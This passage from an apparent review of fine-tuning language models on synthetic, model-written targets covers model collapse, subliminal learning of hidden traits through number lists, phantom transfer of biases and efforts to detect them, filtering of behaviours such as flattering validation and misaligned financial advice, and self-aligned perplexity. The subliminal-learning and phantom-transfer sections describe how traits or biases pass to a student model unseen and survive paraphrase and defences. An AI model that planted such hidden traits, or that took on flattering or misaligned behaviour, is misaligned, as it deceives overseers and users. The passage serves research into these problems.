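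Later research suggests how the harm spreads. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which a model trained on new facts gave the names in the training answers a higher probability even in irrelevant contexts. For example, a model that has just learned that one town is in Hubbard County might start placing other towns there. The paper also cites evidence that models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they saw for unfamiliar training questions, so confident, specific training answers lead to confident, specific guesses.

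Jeong and colleagues' clinical study, described earlier, found a similar problem in longer text when edits added details that weren't in the prompt.

### Diversity and model collapse

Model-written answers tend to be less varied than human ones, as Schaffelder and Gatt found when both answered the same prompts. Training repeatedly on such text could reduce variety further, a concern that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made famous as "model collapse". As Lambert summarises it, a model repeatedly trained on its own output produces an ever narrower range of text, and rare content disappears first.

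Chance alone can cause this. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a question take an unusual approach. A sample of 100 answers will miss that approach 37% of the time. A model that reproduced such a sample exactly would never use the approach, and neither would any model trained on its output. On average over many runs, the approach would still appear in 1% of answers, which fits the earlier result that training on unfiltered samples changes nothing on average. But in any single run, its frequency drifts up and down until it reaches 0% or 100%.

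The classic model collapse result depends on each model training only on data from the model before it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) notes that severe collapse can happen in this setting even when the model is just a bell curve. The main objection is that developers usually keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that adding synthetic data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, prevents collapse rather than just delaying it.

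A simple calculation shows why. Suppose someone estimates an average from n numbers from real data, with error variance v. They then generate n new numbers centred on that estimate, and the next person estimates the average from those.

- If each person uses only the newest numbers, every generation adds another error of the same size. The variance grows to 2v, then 3v, and reaches Gv after G generations.
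- If each person uses all the numbers so far, the newest batch is only 1/G of the data, so it adds only v/G². The total is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), named after that constant, describes the same approach of fitting every generation to the original data plus all synthetic data produced since.

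Researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that it can be worse in larger models. *Position* (2025), by contrast, argues that people misunderstand model collapse, and that a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent it but isn't strictly necessary.

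Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture of real and synthetic data with the same amount of purely real data. In the averaging example, accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, since it stays below 1.64v. But if all G batches had been real, the variance would have fallen to v/G, so synthetic data is still much worse than real data there. *When Models Don't Collapse* adds that some models can collapse severely even when the old data is kept.

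Lambert considers collapse an outdated worry for SFT. He says it mostly affects a single model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, and that developers avoid it by including human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. He seems right about the most severe form of collapse. A single round of SFT on synthetic targets also starts from a model that has learned from a huge amount of human text. But a quality filter can also reduce variety, because it may keep rejecting the same unusual answers. The theory is also of little help in predicting milder losses, such as every answer having the same structure.

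Using several teachers doesn't always help either. The extra variety can be very useful, but it can also dilute the best answers. Ren, Chen and Liu had three teacher models answer the same 1,000 questions using several kinds of prompt. Training Llama 3 on six combined sets of answers gave 49.0% accuracy on a task involving software tools, while the best single set gave 54.7% with a sixth of the data. For Qwen2.5 on the same task, the combination gave 58.4% and the best single set 46.1%.

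### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Text from another model can carry traits that nobody can see by reading it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the basic experiment:

1. Give a model a system prompt that says it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
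2. Throw out any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists, without the prompt about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The method is context distillation, described earlier, with the student's starting model as the teacher. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats. Surprisingly, this effect appears in answers unrelated to the training data.

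The effect seems to depend on the two models being closely related. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found substantially weaker transfer between different models than within the same one. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that transfer was noisier between model families.

Its main result is that more data can make a hidden trait easier to pick up. Suppose a trait raises the frequency of some number from 10% to 10.5%. In 1,000 samples, chance typically moves the frequency by about 0.95 percentage points, which hides the 0.5-point difference. In 100,000 samples, chance moves it by only about 0.095 points, so the difference is clear.

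Nief and colleagues argue that the transfer of a teacher model's preferences through number data is fragile. It depends on the LoRA rank, which controls how many weights the method adds and trains. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

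The effect also depended on using the same system prompt as in training. The model that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the default Qwen prompt. When they turned off the trained weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that the student had learned to express the trait in response to that word.

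Calling subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA may go too far. Nief and colleagues mostly tested preferences for animals in two small open models. The strongest and most consistent results came from OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method isn't public. LoRA is also widely used, so a problem confined to LoRA would still affect many developers.

Paraphrasing doesn't reliably remove the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gisler and colleagues (2026), who found that the trait could still transfer through faithful paraphrases and even through text whose meaning contradicted it. Having a model restate a teacher's answer may therefore improve the fit without removing everything the teacher passed on.

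Detection is difficult, but it is easier for a developer who knows where the targets came from. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied a related problem, in which a student picks up a bias from data even after every explicit reference to it has been removed. They report that none of the defences tested in earlier work reliably removed or detected the bias, even when the defender knew what to look for. Their method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts the numbers for a clean answer, and looks for a topic that matches the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.83 when they knew which teacher had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't.

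### When filtering out a behaviour doesn't work

Even an ordinary, visible behaviour can survive filtering. In 2026, Rosser and Lee trained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 SFT examples and looked for behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, or telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every example by how much it seemed to contribute to each behaviour, removed the 10% or 25% with the highest scores, and trained again.

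For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% didn't make the model use such wording any less. In another test, Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from all the training text, and the model used bold just as often.

Scoring did help when Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to general questions 18.7% of the time. Removing a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9%, while removing the half that a model judge scored highest reduced it to zero. Filtering can therefore work very well when the behaviour comes from a distinct group of bad examples.

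Rosser and Lee's best guess is that many of the other behaviours were already in the model before SFT, as part of a general way of acting like an assistant, so almost any SFT data could bring them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours, which supports this. OLMo 3 had also seen instructions and reasoning traces in an earlier stage of training, so it would have had plenty of opportunity to learn the behaviours then.

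Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, training on coding problems alone didn't increase it, and adding the removed examples to the coding data brought it back. This fits the earlier evidence that a developer's choice of refusal targets has a large effect.

The experiment used one model, trained with LoRA on about 1% of the full dataset. The resulting assistant gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the fully trained version. Filtering might work better at a larger scale, but the results are a good reason to test the trained model for an unwanted behaviour instead of assuming that clean data has removed it.

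### Fit to the student

Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a target fits the student, can be misleading. Ren, Chen and Liu asked GPT-4o to write answers that were as repetitive as possible. On a set of common-sense questions, these had a perplexity of 4.5 under Mistral, compared with 6.3 for GPT-4o's normal answers. Repetition makes each next word easy to predict, even though Mistral would be very unlikely to write that way itself.

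They propose a measure called self-aligned perplexity, which shows the student an example of its own writing before scoring the target:

1. Choose a small number of training questions, such as 50, and have the student answer them.
2. Have each possible teacher answer the same questions.
3. For each teacher's answer, put the student's answer to a different question in the prompt, with an instruction to follow its style. Using a different question prevents the student from copying the answer.
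4. Compute the perplexity of the teacher's answer after this prompt, and average the results for each teacher.
5. Use the teacher with the lowest average to write the full dataset.

In symbols, the score for an answer y with N tokens to question xᵢ is

exp[ −(1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | xᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where sᵢ₊₁ is the student's answer to the next question. The only change from ordinary perplexity is the addition of sᵢ₊₁. In a test of this idea, the researchers put an answer in GPT-4o's normal style in the prompt. The perplexity of its other normal answers fell to 6.0, and that of the repetitive ones rose to 6.7, which reversed the ranking.

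They tested the method on 16 tasks with three student models, choosing between teachers and between prompts for the same teacher. The chosen data gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, a fairly small gain over 63.0% for the average option and about 63.5% for always using Claude's direct answers, the best single option. The choice hardly mattered on tasks where training on 1,000 examples was little better than training on 100. It mattered much more on the software-tool task, where Qwen scored 45.7% after training on Claude's answers and 33.9% after training on one set of GPT-4o's.

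The rankings were only moderately accurate. On tasks where more data helped, the correlation between the predicted order and the real one averaged 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. The alternative of briefly training the student on 100 examples from each option and picking the best gave a correlation of 0.22 or 0.36, depending on the training settings. It also gave slightly lower average accuracy and needed more computation. Self-aligned perplexity was also unreliable with very few questions. With three different sets of ten questions, the correlations for Llama 3 were 0.33, 0.39 and 0.08.

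The method can help a developer choose between several competent teachers, but it can't show whether their answers are right. A student's own mistakes, written in its usual style, would probably score very well. The method also predicts how well the student will learn the new task, but not how much it will forget. In the same experiments, training on answers without reasoning sometimes gave the best score on the task itself, but it hurt performance on other tasks more than training on model-written explanations did.
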